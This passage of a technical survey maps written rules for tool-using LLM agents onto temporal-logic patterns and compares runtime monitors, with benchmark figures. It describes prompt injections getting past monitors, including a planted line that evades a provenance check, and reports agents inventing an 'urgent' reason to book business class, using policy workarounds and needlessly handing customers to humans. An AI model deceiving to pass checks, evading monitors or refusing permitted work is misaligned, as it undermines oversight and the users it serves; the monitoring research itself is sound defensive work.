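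Completion fell in some groups of tasks, which the averages don't show. In healthcare, it fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after a block, although it could have. When tasks are grouped by number of rules, completion fell in three of the five groups, including a drop from 93% to 78% on tasks with only one or two rules. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 68% of the permitted ones.

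Most of the violations ContrAgent caught in this domain concerned a value or a threshold, such as an amount above a limit, rather than order. Xiao and colleagues also applied their rules to recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models, and such violations made up between 74% and 100% of those detected for every model. Overall, the rules caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. They caught only 55% of the 95 unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, although they had blocked 98% of the forbidden tasks in the live test with the same model. The researchers attribute the misses to requirements for which their library has no rule.

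In a test on AgentDojo, ContrAgent's monitor checks where a value came from. It blocks a call with side effects if the call's target, such as an email address, appeared in a tool's output, was never mentioned by the user, and isn't a legitimate target for the task. Applied to recorded runs by 22 models, this rule cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which aren't available in real use. A version that learned its rules from the recorded attacks cut the share to 1.7%, but it was tested on those same attacks. On GPT-4o, a classifier that looks for injected text cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 8.0%, compared with 11.1% for ContrAgent without learned rules. However, with the classifier the agent completed only 41.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 72.6% without a defence.

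Two of the three authors are at Sponsio Labs, and the code derives from that company's open-source monitor.

The evidence for ordering rules is stronger in their last test, on 4,464 recorded τ²-bench runs. τ²-bench counts a run as a success if the database ends in the right state. The researchers wrote 37 rules from the policies and checked whether successful runs also followed them. A program can check all 37 from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, but for every one of those tasks, at least one attempt broke a rule.

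That zero comes mainly from a rule in the policies that forbids the agent to write text to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without the rule, the share of tasks that it solved four times without a violation rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Other models broke rules on order. In 46% of its successful telecom runs, o4-mini took an action before it had looked up the customer's data usage, a precedence violation that the benchmark's own score doesn't detect.

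## What share of written agent rules fits the catalogue?

In τ-bench's airline policy, 31 of the 35 rules fit a pattern and scope from the catalogue, which gives a rough estimate of the share. Only 12 of them fit as written. The other 19 fit once the formula can require two events to concern the same reservation, customer or payment method.

These counts come from this reference's own reading of one policy, and no second reader checked them. Research teams have published long lists of agent rules, but the lists discussed below sort the rules by topic or kind of failure, not by pattern. A large count by pattern from 1999 is available for comparison, but it covers quite different systems.

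### The 1999 survey

Dwyer and two colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and decided by hand which pattern and scope each one matched.

| Pattern | Specifications | Share of all 555 | With global scope |
|--|--|--|--|
| Response | 245 | 44% | 241 |
| Universality | 119 | 21% | 110 |
| Absence | 85 | 15% | 41 |
| Precedence | 26 | 5% | 25 |
| Existence | 26 | 5% | 12 |
| Response chain | 8 | 1% | 8 |
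| Precedence chain | 1 | under 1% | 1 |
| Bounded existence | 1 | under 1% | 0 |
| No pattern | 44 | 8% | not recorded |

The first eight rows total 511 specifications, or 92%, and 438 of those have global scope. The paper reports the share with global scope as 80%, which counts the 44 unmatched specifications in the total. Among specifications that matched a pattern, the share is 86%.

The 92% share depends on a generous definition of a match. In 41 specifications, a response had to come without a particular other event in between, and in 8 it had to come at the next step. Dwyer and colleagues found these two variants during the survey, added notes on them to the catalogue and counted all 49 specifications as matches. Without those 49, the share is 83%. Dwyer and colleagues also counted faulty formulas as matches if the intended requirement was clear and fitted a pattern.

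The authors, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications, 139 of them after the catalogue existed. All 139 matched a pattern, as did 89% of the other 416.

*Specifying Temporal Patterns*, a 2001 page by the same group about the specification language Bandera, gives higher figures, with over 94% of more than 600 specifications matching a pattern. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. If the 44 unmatched specifications from 1999 still matched nothing, a share above 94% would require more than 733 specifications. Either the collection had grown well past 600, or the group had found patterns for some of the 44. The page has no breakdown, so the 1999 figures are the better ones to use.

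### Counting the rules of an airline policy

The agent in τ-bench's airline tasks books, changes and cancels flights, and can send travel certificates as compensation. The count of its rules follows this codebook:

- A rule is a statement that the agent can obey or break. Facts ("refunds take 5 to 7 business days"), permissions and reminders don't count, and a repeated rule counts once.
- A proposition may test a call's tool name, arguments and result, or whether a message asks for, supplies or agrees to something specific. It may not judge whether the agent's wording is true or fair.
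- A rule *fits as written* if every proposition can be tested on one event alone.
- A rule *fits once arguments are bound* if two events must concern the same thing, or if a call has to agree with the result of an earlier one.
- A rule is *not about order* if no pattern captures it with such propositions.

A limit on the contents of a single call, such as "at most five passengers", counts as an absence pattern because it forbids any call that exceeds the limit. Such a limit would also have counted as a match in 1999.

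| Class | Pattern | Number | Rules |
|--|--|--|--|
| Fits as written | Absence | 9 | One tool call at a time; no text to the user in the same turn as a call; at most five passengers; the same flights and cabin for all passengers; at most one certificate; at most one credit card; at most three gift cards; the same cabin on all flights of a reservation; no insurance added after booking |
| Fits as written | Precedence | 3 | Get the user ID before asking about the trip; offer insurance before booking; offer compensation only after the user complains and asks for it |
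| Fits once bound | Precedence, on an earlier step | 5 | Collect each passenger's details before booking; get the user and reservation IDs before a change; get a payment method from the user before changing flights; get the IDs and the reason before cancelling; confirm the facts before compensating for a cancelled flight |
| Fits once bound | Precedence chain | 2 | List the details, get a yes, then update the database; for a delay, confirm the facts, change or cancel the reservation, then compensate |
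| Fits once bound | Precedence, on a fact in the database | 11 | Book only available flights; pay only with methods in the user's profile; charge for bags above the allowance; no flight changes in basic economy; keep the origin, destination and trip type; charge the difference for a new cabin; never remove bags; keep the number of passengers; cancel only under the listed conditions; cancel only whole trips not yet flown; no compensation for regular members in economy without insurance |
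| Fits once bound | Response | 1 | Transfer the user to a human if part of the trip has been flown |
| Not about order | None | 4 | No information from outside the conversation and tools; no subjective comments; deny requests against the policy; transfer to a human if and only if the request is out of scope |

Thirty-one of the rules (89%) fit a pattern, close to the 92% reported in 1999, but only 12 (34%) fit as written. Even when a rule fits, the catalogue's formula can't always be copied unchanged. For example, the formula for the rule on confirmation needs the renewal and cancellation described earlier.

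Three clauses could have gone another way:

- **"Only make one tool call at a time."** In the traces defined here, each event contains one call, so a trace can't show two calls made at once. The rule counts as absence because a log that marks each turn would make it a test on a single turn. Xiao and colleagues check the neighbouring rule on text and tool calls in the same turn. If the log has no turns, neither rule fits.
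- **The transfer to a human "if and only if" the request is out of scope.** "Only if" suggests precedence, and "if" suggests response. But no single event shows that a request is out of scope, since this depends on the whole policy. The clause therefore counts as not about order. The narrower rule about flown trips does fit, because a lookup shows whether the user has flown a segment.
- **The offer of travel insurance.** The clause doesn't state when the agent must ask. As a response to the user's request to book, it would allow the agent to ask after the booking. Another clause forbids adding insurance later, so the agent has to ask first, which makes the rule a precedence.

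Counting the two rules on turns as not fitting would lower the number that fit to 29 of the 35 rules (83%). Counting the transfer clause as fitting would instead raise it to 32 (91%).

τ²-bench has its own airline policy. The rules that researchers have drawn from it agree with the older text on cancellation, checked bags, payment methods and the amounts of compensation. That leaves room for differences elsewhere, so the count applies only to τ-bench's version.

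### Soteria's rules

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes a plan before it calls any tool. A program verifier checks the plan against a set of rules, and during the run a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. A language model drafted the rules from the policy text, and the researchers corrected them and added missing ones. The rules cover the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that involve files, documents and the command line.

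He and colleagues group the rules by topic. Sorted by pattern instead, on this reference's reading, they look like this:

| Rules | Precedence | Absence | Response |
|--|--|--|--|
| Airline (24) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop (33) | 31 | 2 | 0 |
| Toolathlon (41) | 25 | 14 | 2 |

All 24 airline formulas require that some call come only after another. For example, the agent can cancel a reservation only after looking it up and checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. In 21 of the 24, the two calls must share a value or one must agree with the other's result. The other three are two rules on transfers to a human and one that requires a flight-status check before compensation.

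Even limits on a single call follow the precedence pattern. In the airline policy, "at most three gift cards" restricts only the contents of a booking, but the corresponding formula also requires an earlier lookup of the same user.

The airline policy's first rule, that the agent must get the user's explicit yes before any update, is missing from the list because the traces record tool calls but not user messages. He et al. formalised only rules on state-changing actions that a monitor can enforce over such a trace. The confirmation rule is also missing from the shop's list.

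Some of the formulas are weaker than the clauses they come from. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires that an earlier status check returned "cancelled" or "delayed", so together they allow $100 per passenger for a delay. No formula requires the agent to change or cancel the reservation before compensating for a delay.

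The rule against removing bags has the same weakness as plain precedence. It compares the new number of bags with *some* earlier lookup of the reservation. Suppose the agent looks up a reservation with one free bag, raises the number to three and then lowers it to two. The old lookup shows one bag, so the formula is true even though the agent removed a bag. The formula should use the latest known number, updated after each lookup or change.

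One recorded run raises a question about the policy itself. A user asked to cancel two reservations, and the agent, running without a monitor, upgraded one to business class and then cancelled both. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Yet under τ-bench's text, the agent may change the cabin of any reservation, and business-class reservations can always be cancelled. No clause forbids the combination, and neither does any of the 24 formulas if the agent looks up the reservation again after the upgrade. An airline that objects to this needs one more rule, with a copy for each reservation:

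```
G(upgrade → WX G ¬cancel)
```

The two response rules in the Toolathlon list require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. The verifier can reject a plan that contains a write without a later read, and the monitor checks again when the task ends.

In tests on 207 tasks with four models, no run with Soteria violated any rule. As with Agent-C, this follows from the design, so the gains in task success are more informative. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best competing monitor. The advantage may be small for GPT-5.4 mini, which averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec over five runs with a reduced planning budget. The confidence intervals for these averages overlap.

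### LeanGuard's rules

Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for LeanGuard: 17 for the shop, 14 for the airline and 14 for a telecom company. They list the rules by the kind of failure each one catches, and for some rules only the name and category indicate the pattern. The classification below is therefore less certain than the one for Soteria.

| Kind of rule | Number | Pattern |
|--|--|--|
| The tool is permitted and its arguments are well formed | 6 | Absence |
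| The order, flight or account is in the right state, or the policy allows the action | 18 | Absence |
| The order, reservation or line belongs to the customer | 7 | Absence or precedence |
| The agent has identified the customer or looked up the record first | 6 | Precedence |
| The customer has confirmed this exact action | 3 | Precedence, with one confirmation per action |
| The agent modifies or exchanges an order at most once | 2 | Bounded existence |
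| Unclear | 3 | |

The ownership rules could be classified either way because they combine a fact from the database with the identity the agent established earlier in the conversation. The unclear rules are a strict one about the customer's identity and two shop rules missing from the list of failures. One of these two shop rules is probably the requirement that a cancellation give an allowed reason, which would fit the absence pattern.

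None of the classified rules is a response, and LeanGuard's language cannot express one. Its three temporal operators refer only to the past, covering the previous event, some earlier event, or everything since an earlier event. A rule can therefore require that something has happened before a call, but not that something will happen afterwards.

LeanGuard has far more absence rules than Soteria, although both are based on τ²-bench's shop and airline policies. The main reason is that their monitors have access to different data. For example, the agent may cancel only pending orders. LeanGuard reads the order's status from the live database when the agent proposes the call, so it uses an absence rule that forbids cancelling an order that isn't pending. Soteria's monitor reads only the trace, so its rule requires an earlier lookup that returned "pending". If the warehouse processes the order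 after that lookup, Soteria's formula still allows the cancellation, and only the tool itself can refuse it.

The two lists also differ on repeated actions. LeanGuard limits each order to one exchange, and Sankar and colleagues don't list this among the rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy. Soteria's shop rules have no such limit. In τ-bench, the exchange tool accepts only orders marked "delivered", and an exchange changes that status, so the tool already blocks a second one.

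### Has precedence displaced response?

Precedence has plausibly replaced response as the most common pattern, because rules for agents mostly concern what must happen before a risky call. The table compares the patterns in the four sets of rules. Chains are counted under their basic pattern. Percentages are shares of the rules that fit the catalogue, except for LeanGuard, where they are shares of all 45 rules.

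| Pattern | 1999 survey (511) | Airline policy (31) | Airline policy, if the monitor reads the database (31) | Soteria (98) | LeanGuard (45) |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Response | 253 (50%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (2%) | 0 |
| Absence and universality | 204 (40%) | 9 (29%) | 20 (65%) | 16 (16%) | 24 (53%) |
| Precedence | 27 (5%) | 21 (68%) | 10 (32%) | 80 (82%) | 9 (20%) |
| Existence and bounded existence | 27 (5%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (4%) |
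| Ownership or unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (22%) |

Response is rare in every set of agent rules, but whether precedence is the most common pattern depends on whether the monitor can read the database. In the airline policy, 11 of the 21 precedence rules compare a call with a fact in the database. If the monitor can read the database, these become absence rules, like the rule on pending orders, and absence becomes the most common pattern, as it is in LeanGuard. The other ten concern what the user said or which step the agent has completed, so they remain precedence rules either way.

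The response pattern is nearly absent for more than one reason. The 1999 specifications came from systems such as communication protocols and operating systems, where the main worry is often that a request gets no answer. One example requires that a server asking for registration eventually be registered. An airline agent has a similar duty to do what the customer asks, but the policy doesn't list it as a rule. The benchmark checks separately whether the agent completed the task.

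People who write rules for monitors also have little reason to include duties, because a monitor works by refusing calls. LeanGuard's language excludes duties, while Soteria can check them but has only two among its 98 rules. Tooling alone therefore doesn't explain the shift. The airline policy also suggests this, since it was written in plain English without any monitor's limits and has only one response rule that fits. It would have only three even if the duties to deny forbidden requests and to transfer out-of-scope ones counted as responses.

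The mix of patterns differs in other sources. Of the four order-dependent problems that Li and colleagues described in published skills, one is a precedence rule, one is a limit on repetitions, and two are absence rules with the scope "after". This sample is tiny, but it comes from software tools, while most of the lists above are based on customer service policies.

A rule's pattern also indicates little about how often agents break it. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 runs without a monitor, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed something. Seventeen broke a rule on the sequence of events, such as identifying the customer first. Fourteen broke a rule on the state of a customer's order or account, and three were calls the policy prohibits outright (one call counts twice). Precedence accounts for about a fifth of LeanGuard's rules, but about half of these violations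 concerned sequence. The count leaves out missing confirmations, which a replay can't detect, so the true share of sequence violations is probably higher.

### How the samples were selected

Requirements that nobody could formalise had little chance of entering the 1999 survey. Dwyer and colleagues took their examples from verification papers, researchers who had built or used verification tools, requests to mailing lists and newsgroups, and students on a verification course. These people had already decided that a requirement was worth writing in a formal language, so their examples would not have included one such as "the display should be easy to read".

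The catalogue also influenced what people wrote. Dwyer and colleagues report that 5% of the specifications written by them and their circle had a scope other than global before the catalogue existed, and 33% did afterwards. They suggest that a list of patterns may lead people to write more complex specifications. Giving policy writers such a list would probably have a similar effect on any later count of their rules.

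The agent rule lists are more selective. Soteria's contains only rules that a monitor can enforce on tool calls, and LeanGuard's covers only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. Such lists can show which patterns are common but not what share of written rules fits, because rules that didn't fit were left out. VIGIL's test set has the same limit, because Li and colleagues excluded runs when they couldn't tie the violation to specific events in the trace.

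LeanGuard's experiments give some idea of what the filter removed. Sankar and colleagues had a language model read the finished conversations and flag any executed call that seemed to break the benchmark's written policy. In the runs with LeanGuard, the model flagged 182 calls, all of which the monitor had allowed. LeanGuard had a relevant rule for 108 of them, and the model and the monitor disagreed about whether the customer had consented or about facts that only the monitor could see. Another 69 concerned behaviour that no LeanGuard rule covers, including 23 transfers to a human. The remaining five only read data.

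These figures are rough because the judge made mistakes. Some of the 69 calls didn't break the policy, such as those the judge flagged because of the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests. But the transfers match the clause that didn't fit in the airline count. Soteria's rules on transfers require only that the agent look up certain records first, so an agent can follow them and still transfer a customer it could have helped. In 23 shop tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, running without a monitor, transferred the customer to a human when it should have changed an order. In one of these, it had already looked up the user, the order and the product.

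The airline count has no such filter because it includes every rule in the policy, but the policy itself is unusual. It was designed together with τ-bench's database and tools, so most of its rules mention something that a tool can look up or change. A policy written for human staff probably relies more on judgement, as in "be flexible with loyal customers", and fewer of its rules would fit the catalogue.

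## Which agent rules need something other than a pattern?

Some rules fit a pattern once their author defines a suitable proposition. For example, "Delete at most ten messages per call" is an absence rule if delete_over_10 is true of any call that deletes more than ten messages. Other rules don't fit a pattern, however carefully their author defines the tests on single events. The table lists six kinds of these rules, starting with the one closest to the catalogue.

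| Example rule | Nearest pattern | What the pattern lacks | Does a better proposition help? |
|--|--|--|--|
| Pay only the payee and amount that the user confirmed | Precedence | A link between values in two events | Only if someone can list all the values beforehand |
| Cancel only within 24 hours of booking | Precedence | A clock | Yes, if a tool reports the booking's age |
| Query the database only after an approval, with several agents at work | Precedence | A single order of events | No |
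| Book business class only for an urgent reason | Precedence | A judgement about text | Only if a button or form replaces the text |
| Private data must not influence an outgoing email | Absence, after reading | A comparison between runs | No |
| Escalate rarely | Bounded existence | A count over many runs | No |

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish agent policies that depend only on the current call, those that compare values across the trace, those that limit how far back an event counts, and those about the meaning of free text. In their view, a monitor that checks the structure of a trace can't decide policies about meaning.

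### The payee and amount must match

The precedence formula ¬pay W confirm does not fully capture the rule "pay only the payee and amount that the user confirmed", as three runs show. Each event now includes its payee and its amount in euros.

```
correct        confirm(Acme, 34)   pay(Acme, 34)
wrong payee    confirm(Acme, 34)   pay(Apex, 34)
wrong amount   confirm(Acme, 34)   pay(Acme, 340)
```

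All three runs satisfy the formula because a confirmation comes before each payment. Renewal doesn't help because each run has only one payment. The rule needs argument binding, which requires two events to concern the same thing, but a proposition tests only one event.

Someone could define a separate proposition for every combination of payee and amount. With 100 payees and whole-euro amounts up to 1,000, that takes 100,000 copies of the formula. No copy covers a payee missing from the list, so the agent could pay that payee without asking.

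A quantified formula uses variables for the values instead:

```
∀p ∀a (¬pay(p, a) W confirm(p, a))
```

∀p ∀a means "for every payee p and every amount a". The run with the wrong payee violates the formula because the agent pays Apex 34 euros and the user never confirmed that payment. The run with the wrong amount also violates it because the agent pays Acme 340 euros, which the user never confirmed either. The correct run satisfies the formula.

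A monitor can keep a table of confirmed payments and look up each proposed payment there, so it doesn't need to store a copy of the formula for each possible value. If it deletes a payment's row once the agent has paid, it also enforces renewal. Unlike a single bit, the table can hold more than one unused confirmation.

*AgentLTL* handles quantifiers by collecting values from the trace and checking the formula for each one. The rule's author decides where the values come from, and a wrong choice can make the rule miss violations. If the author collects payees only from confirmations, the program never checks the formula for Apex, which has no confirmation, and the payment to Apex goes through. The collection has to include the payee in the proposed call.

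Leaving out the binding can also make a rule too strict. Anand and colleagues point out that MENTOR's ban on flights under 500 km would then apply to every route if any one distance were that short.

The value to match can come from a tool instead of the user. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a new policy for the monitor for each request, before the agent starts. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first and stores the result in a variable. It then allows a payment only to Acme, and only if the amount matches the stored list.

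It isn't always clear which earlier event to match. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both jobs begin with an inbox search. After the first search, the policy doesn't determine which job the search belongs to, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. When the agent later forwards a message, that message is an Acme invoice under only one of them, so Sapien drops the other.

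Attackers can exploit binding if they can write the matching value into the trace. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple check on where a value, such as a payee, came from. In 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged, a single planted line got past it. They closed the gap by accepting a value only from the lookup that was supposed to produce it, without reducing detection or increasing false alarms.

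Their study also shows why binding is hard to evaluate on existing data. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic with quantifiers and clock times. Their general rules required an approval before any risky type of action, but the recorded runs contain no approvals. Without a confirmation, ¬pay W confirm is equivalent to G ¬pay, so the rules flagged every risky action. The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where harmless runs also move money, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

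Some rules require one value to derive from another, but not to equal it. For example, He et al. require a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. Their plan checker records which results contributed to each variable and tests whether the lookup is among those that contributed to the refund amount. This rules out an invented amount, but a refund of ten times the ticket price also derives from the lookup, so checking that the amount is right takes arithmetic.

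### Arithmetic and clock time

Some rules need arithmetic on recorded values, which is a small extension of binding. For example, the airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight. A monitor that has stored the number of passengers can compare the payment with 100 times that number, just as it compares two payees. Sapien's policies do such checks in short Python functions.

Time is harder, because a trace records the order of events and not the hours between them. "Cancel only within 24 hours of booking" resembles the precedence rule ¬cancel W book, which is true of both of these runs:

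```
same day      Mon 09:00 book   Mon 20:00 cancel
two days on   Mon 09:00 book   Wed 09:00 cancel
```

Abid, Dal Zilio and Le Botlan (2013), in *Real-Time Specification Patterns and Tools*, extended the catalogue to cover such cases. They kept the five scopes and added two modifiers. "Within" limits the delay between two events, and "lasting" requires a condition to hold without interruption for a minimum time. Their timed absence pattern fits the cancellation rule. In metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators of LTL, it becomes:

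```
¬book W (book ∧ G[>24h] ¬cancel)
```

G[>24h] ¬cancel means that no cancellation occurs more than 24 hours later. The formula is true of the first run and false of the second. The 24 hours run from the first booking, so each reservation needs its own copy of the formula. With a single copy, a customer who booked one trip on Monday and another on Wednesday couldn't cancel the second on Wednesday afternoon.

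No program can decide in every case whether all possible runs of a system satisfy a formula of metric temporal logic. Abid and colleagues avoid this problem by building a small observer for each pattern, which runs alongside a model of the system and signals an error. A monitor for an agent has an easier task because it checks one finite run with a time on each event, so it only has to compare times.

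The timed patterns can also set a deadline in minutes, whereas VIGIL's bounded response counts events. To check "send the receipt within ten minutes of the booking", the monitor needs its own timer, because if the agent books a flight and then does nothing for an hour, no event arrives to trigger a check.

In customer service, the timed formula often fails because the customer booked in an earlier session. The trace then contains no booking, and the formula allows any cancellation. He et al. solve this with a better proposition. Their plan looks up the reservation, passes its booking time to a tool that returns the hours since then, and continues to the cancellation only if the answer is 24 or less. This makes the rule a precedence pattern again, with a bound reservation number.

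The current time is an input to the plan, so a model that fills it in wrongly can still make an old booking look new to this check. A booking can also pass the 24-hour mark between the check and the cancellation. Both problems disappear if the cancellation tool compares the times itself. The rule is then the plain absence pattern, G ¬late_cancel.

Limits over a moving window need stored times as well. Kekatos and colleagues mention a limit of three actuations of a device in six hours. Suppose an agent may switch a heater at most three times in any six hours, and switches it at 1:00, 2:00, 9:00 and 10:00. Bounded existence with a limit of three forbids the 10:00 switch, although the agent kept to the rule. A monitor can enforce the rule by storing the times of the last three switches. The benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed don't record timestamps, so replaying them can't test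 how well a timed rule works.

### Several agents at once

When several agents work at the same time, the log still lists their events one after another, but the order may only reflect which message reached the log first. Suppose an agent may query a drug database only after a supervisor approves. Agent A gets an approval while agent B queries the database without one:

```
log 1    A: approved    B: query
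log 2    B: query       A: approved
```

The formula ¬query W approved holds for the first log but not the second, although the agents did the same things in both. Separate copies of the rule for A and B would fix this example, but would not work if A obtained the approval and passed the task to B.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore don't treat a run of several agents as a sequence. They order two events only if one *happens before* the other, a relation that Leslie Lamport introduced for distributed computer systems. It has three sources:

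- The events that one agent or tool produces have the order in which it produced them.
- A message comes before everything its recipient does after receiving it.
- A tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before everything an agent does after seeing it.

The relation also holds through intermediate steps, so an approval that A passes to B in a message happens before B's next query. Events that the relation doesn't order are concurrent. Under this relation, "before" means "could have influenced", and each query must have an approval that happens before it. In the two logs above, A's approval and B's query are concurrent, so B breaks the rule in both.

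This reading also covers a single agent that requests approval and sends the query in the same turn. The log may list the approval request first, but the agent wrote the query before it saw the answer. The rule must require the *result* of the approval call to come before the query, since the call itself already does.

Palumbo and colleagues applied such a rule to MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. In 15 trials without their monitor, FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. None went through with FORGE, which blocked 40 queries because each new session needed its own approval. Every answer was correct with and without FORGE, but the average trial took 67 seconds with it and 59 without.

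FORGE tracks what could have influenced a message, so it links each message that a model writes to every message in the model's history, whether or not the model used it. Palumbo and colleagues call the extra links conservative because they can only lead to more blocking, which is true of a ban, such as "send nothing that depends on a secret file", but not of a precondition. If a rule allows a query only when it depends on an approval, an extra link to an old approval that the model ignored can allow a query that the monitor should block. The approval therefore has to match the query in other ways too, such as by coming from the same session.

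### What a message means

MENTOR's travel manual requires an urgent reason for business class, which resembles precedence, ¬book_business W urgent. Suppose "urgent" tests the reason that the agent enters in a form:

```
user message   "Business class, please, I'd like to sleep."
form           reason: urgent client meeting
booking        business class
```

The formula is true of this run, although the traveller gave no urgent reason. Anand and colleagues often saw agents invent an urgent reason and then try to book business class. The proposition should test the user's own words, which requires something that can judge what they mean.

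Keyword matching is unreliable. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by matching patterns in tool names, but the pattern "ack" also matched unrelated Slack tools. After they fixed this error and a similar one, their rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%.

Sapien uses a language model to check rules that ordinary code can't. If the user asks the agent to summarise notes.md and email the summary to Alice, code can check that the agent reads the file first and sends one email to Alice's address, but not that the email is a faithful summary. The policy checks this with a *semantic predicate*, a yes-or-no question to a model about particular values. The model receives the file and the proposed email, and nothing else from the run.

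The notes could contain hidden text that causes the model to answer yes. Even then, the agent can only send one email to Alice after reading the notes, because the checks in code still apply. Tiffany and colleagues stress that a semantic predicate can only narrow what a policy allows.

With ¬book_business W urgent, however, the monitor now ensures only that no business-class booking comes before the judge has answered "urgent", not that the reason was urgent. The logic adds no errors of its own, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. If a judge is right 95% of the time and a run needs ten independent judgements, about 40% of runs contain at least one mistake.

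The effect of a mistaken judgement depends on where the judged proposition sits in the rule. In Sapien's email policy, the judgement is an extra condition on a call that other checks already restrict. In the stop rule G(stop → WX(¬delete W resume)), the judged proposition "stop" is the trigger, so if the judge misses a stop, the ban on deleting never begins and nothing else in the rule protects the mailbox. For consent and stopping, the program can replace the judgement by offering buttons and counting only clicks on them. Nobody can make a button for every urgent reason, though a company could let a manager tick "urgent".

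Tiffany and colleagues measured how much protection remains when the judge is useless. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and that every semantic check passes, then tested whether the policy still allowed any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They compared the policies with a list of permitted tools, which a model also wrote for each task. The table shows the share of attacks that the policies excluded.

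| Benchmark | Attacks | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|--|--|--|--|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 83% to 87% | 93% to 95% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32% | 65% |

Of the attacks that remained, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning. The attacker's text was usually in something the agent wrote, such as a file or the body of an email. The researchers devised the Toolathlon attacks and aimed them at tools that the task needs, which partly explains the lower figures. The analysis assumes that the attacker doesn't influence the first policy, which is written from the user's request alone. It treats the judge as always wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the judge is right.

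The agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks with Sapien than without a policy. The semantic checks caused some of the failures. One blocked the agent from updating a rent "standing order" because the bank's data listed it as a one-time payment.

Part of a rule about meaning can sometimes become an ordinary check. The airline policy forbids the agent from giving information that didn't come from the conversation or its tools. *AgentLTL* has a grounding rule for this, which extracts names, file paths and numbers from the final answer and requires each to appear in some tool's output. The rule catches an invented order number but misses a false statement such as "your bag will arrive today", which contains no name, file path or number to check. It also accepts "5 days" if the only 5 in the tools' output is the number of passengers.

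### Private data and outgoing email

Suppose an assistant with access to employees' medical records must let no private data influence its outgoing email. The nearest pattern is absence in the scope "after", G(read_record → G ¬send). In the following run, the formula forbids a harmless message:

```
read_record   send("12 lunches for Friday, please")
```

Searching each email for text from the record allows the lunch order but misses paraphrases, such as "she'll be away for some months", and leaks that contain no suspicious text. For example, three agents might each read a record and then email a caterer to arrange a day.

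| The record shows that the employee is | Agent A writes | Agent B writes | Agent C writes |
|--|--|--|--|
| ill | Friday | Thursday | Friday |
| well | Friday | Thursday | Thursday |

Agents A and B keep the secret, because they write the same thing whatever the record contains. Agent C leaks it to anyone who knows how C chooses the day. No formula checked on one run at a time can capture the rule. Such a formula would have to be true of both runs of A and both runs of B, and each run of C is also a run of A or B, so the formula would be true of C's runs as well.

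*Non-interference*, which goes back to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), does separate them. It requires that if two runs differ only in the private data, outsiders see the same emails in both. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties.

Language models complicate the comparison because their output also varies by chance. An agent may propose Friday today and Thursday tomorrow even if no private data is involved. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for tool-using agents, uses a probabilistic standard of non-interference, under which private data must not change how likely each visible outcome is. The paper doesn't claim that the defence meets this standard. One way to prove non-interference is to treat two copies of a program as one larger program, but this requires an accurate model of both runs. As the paper explains, a skill's code may not show which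 inputs the agent will choose.

An owner can test for leaks before deployment by running the agent many times with two versions of a record and comparing the emails. A live monitor has only the run in progress, so it needs a substitute for the comparison.

The usual substitute is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data. *SPA* (2026) describes two forms, confidentiality labels that keep sensitive data from recipients who aren't allowed to see it, and integrity labels that keep untrusted data, such as text from a web page, out of actions that require trusted input. Some systems attach more detail. CaMeL, for example, records where each value came from and who may receive it.

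Labels turn the requirement into a rule about a single run, "no outgoing email has the label private". But a model reads its whole context before it writes. If every output inherits the labels of the context, every email written after the model reads its first private record is labelled private, and the rule again forbids harmless emails such as the lunch order.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of such caution with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where the policies mainly had to guard against prompt injection. In all three settings, the prompt repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

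| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|--|--|--|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Information-flow labels | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules on the user's request and the source of each target | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The policy with labels blocks every consequential call once the context contains untrusted text. The other policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, which is another case of argument binding. It let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as the policy with labels did, and it let through slightly more attacks. The agent still completed fewer tasks than with the repeated request alone.

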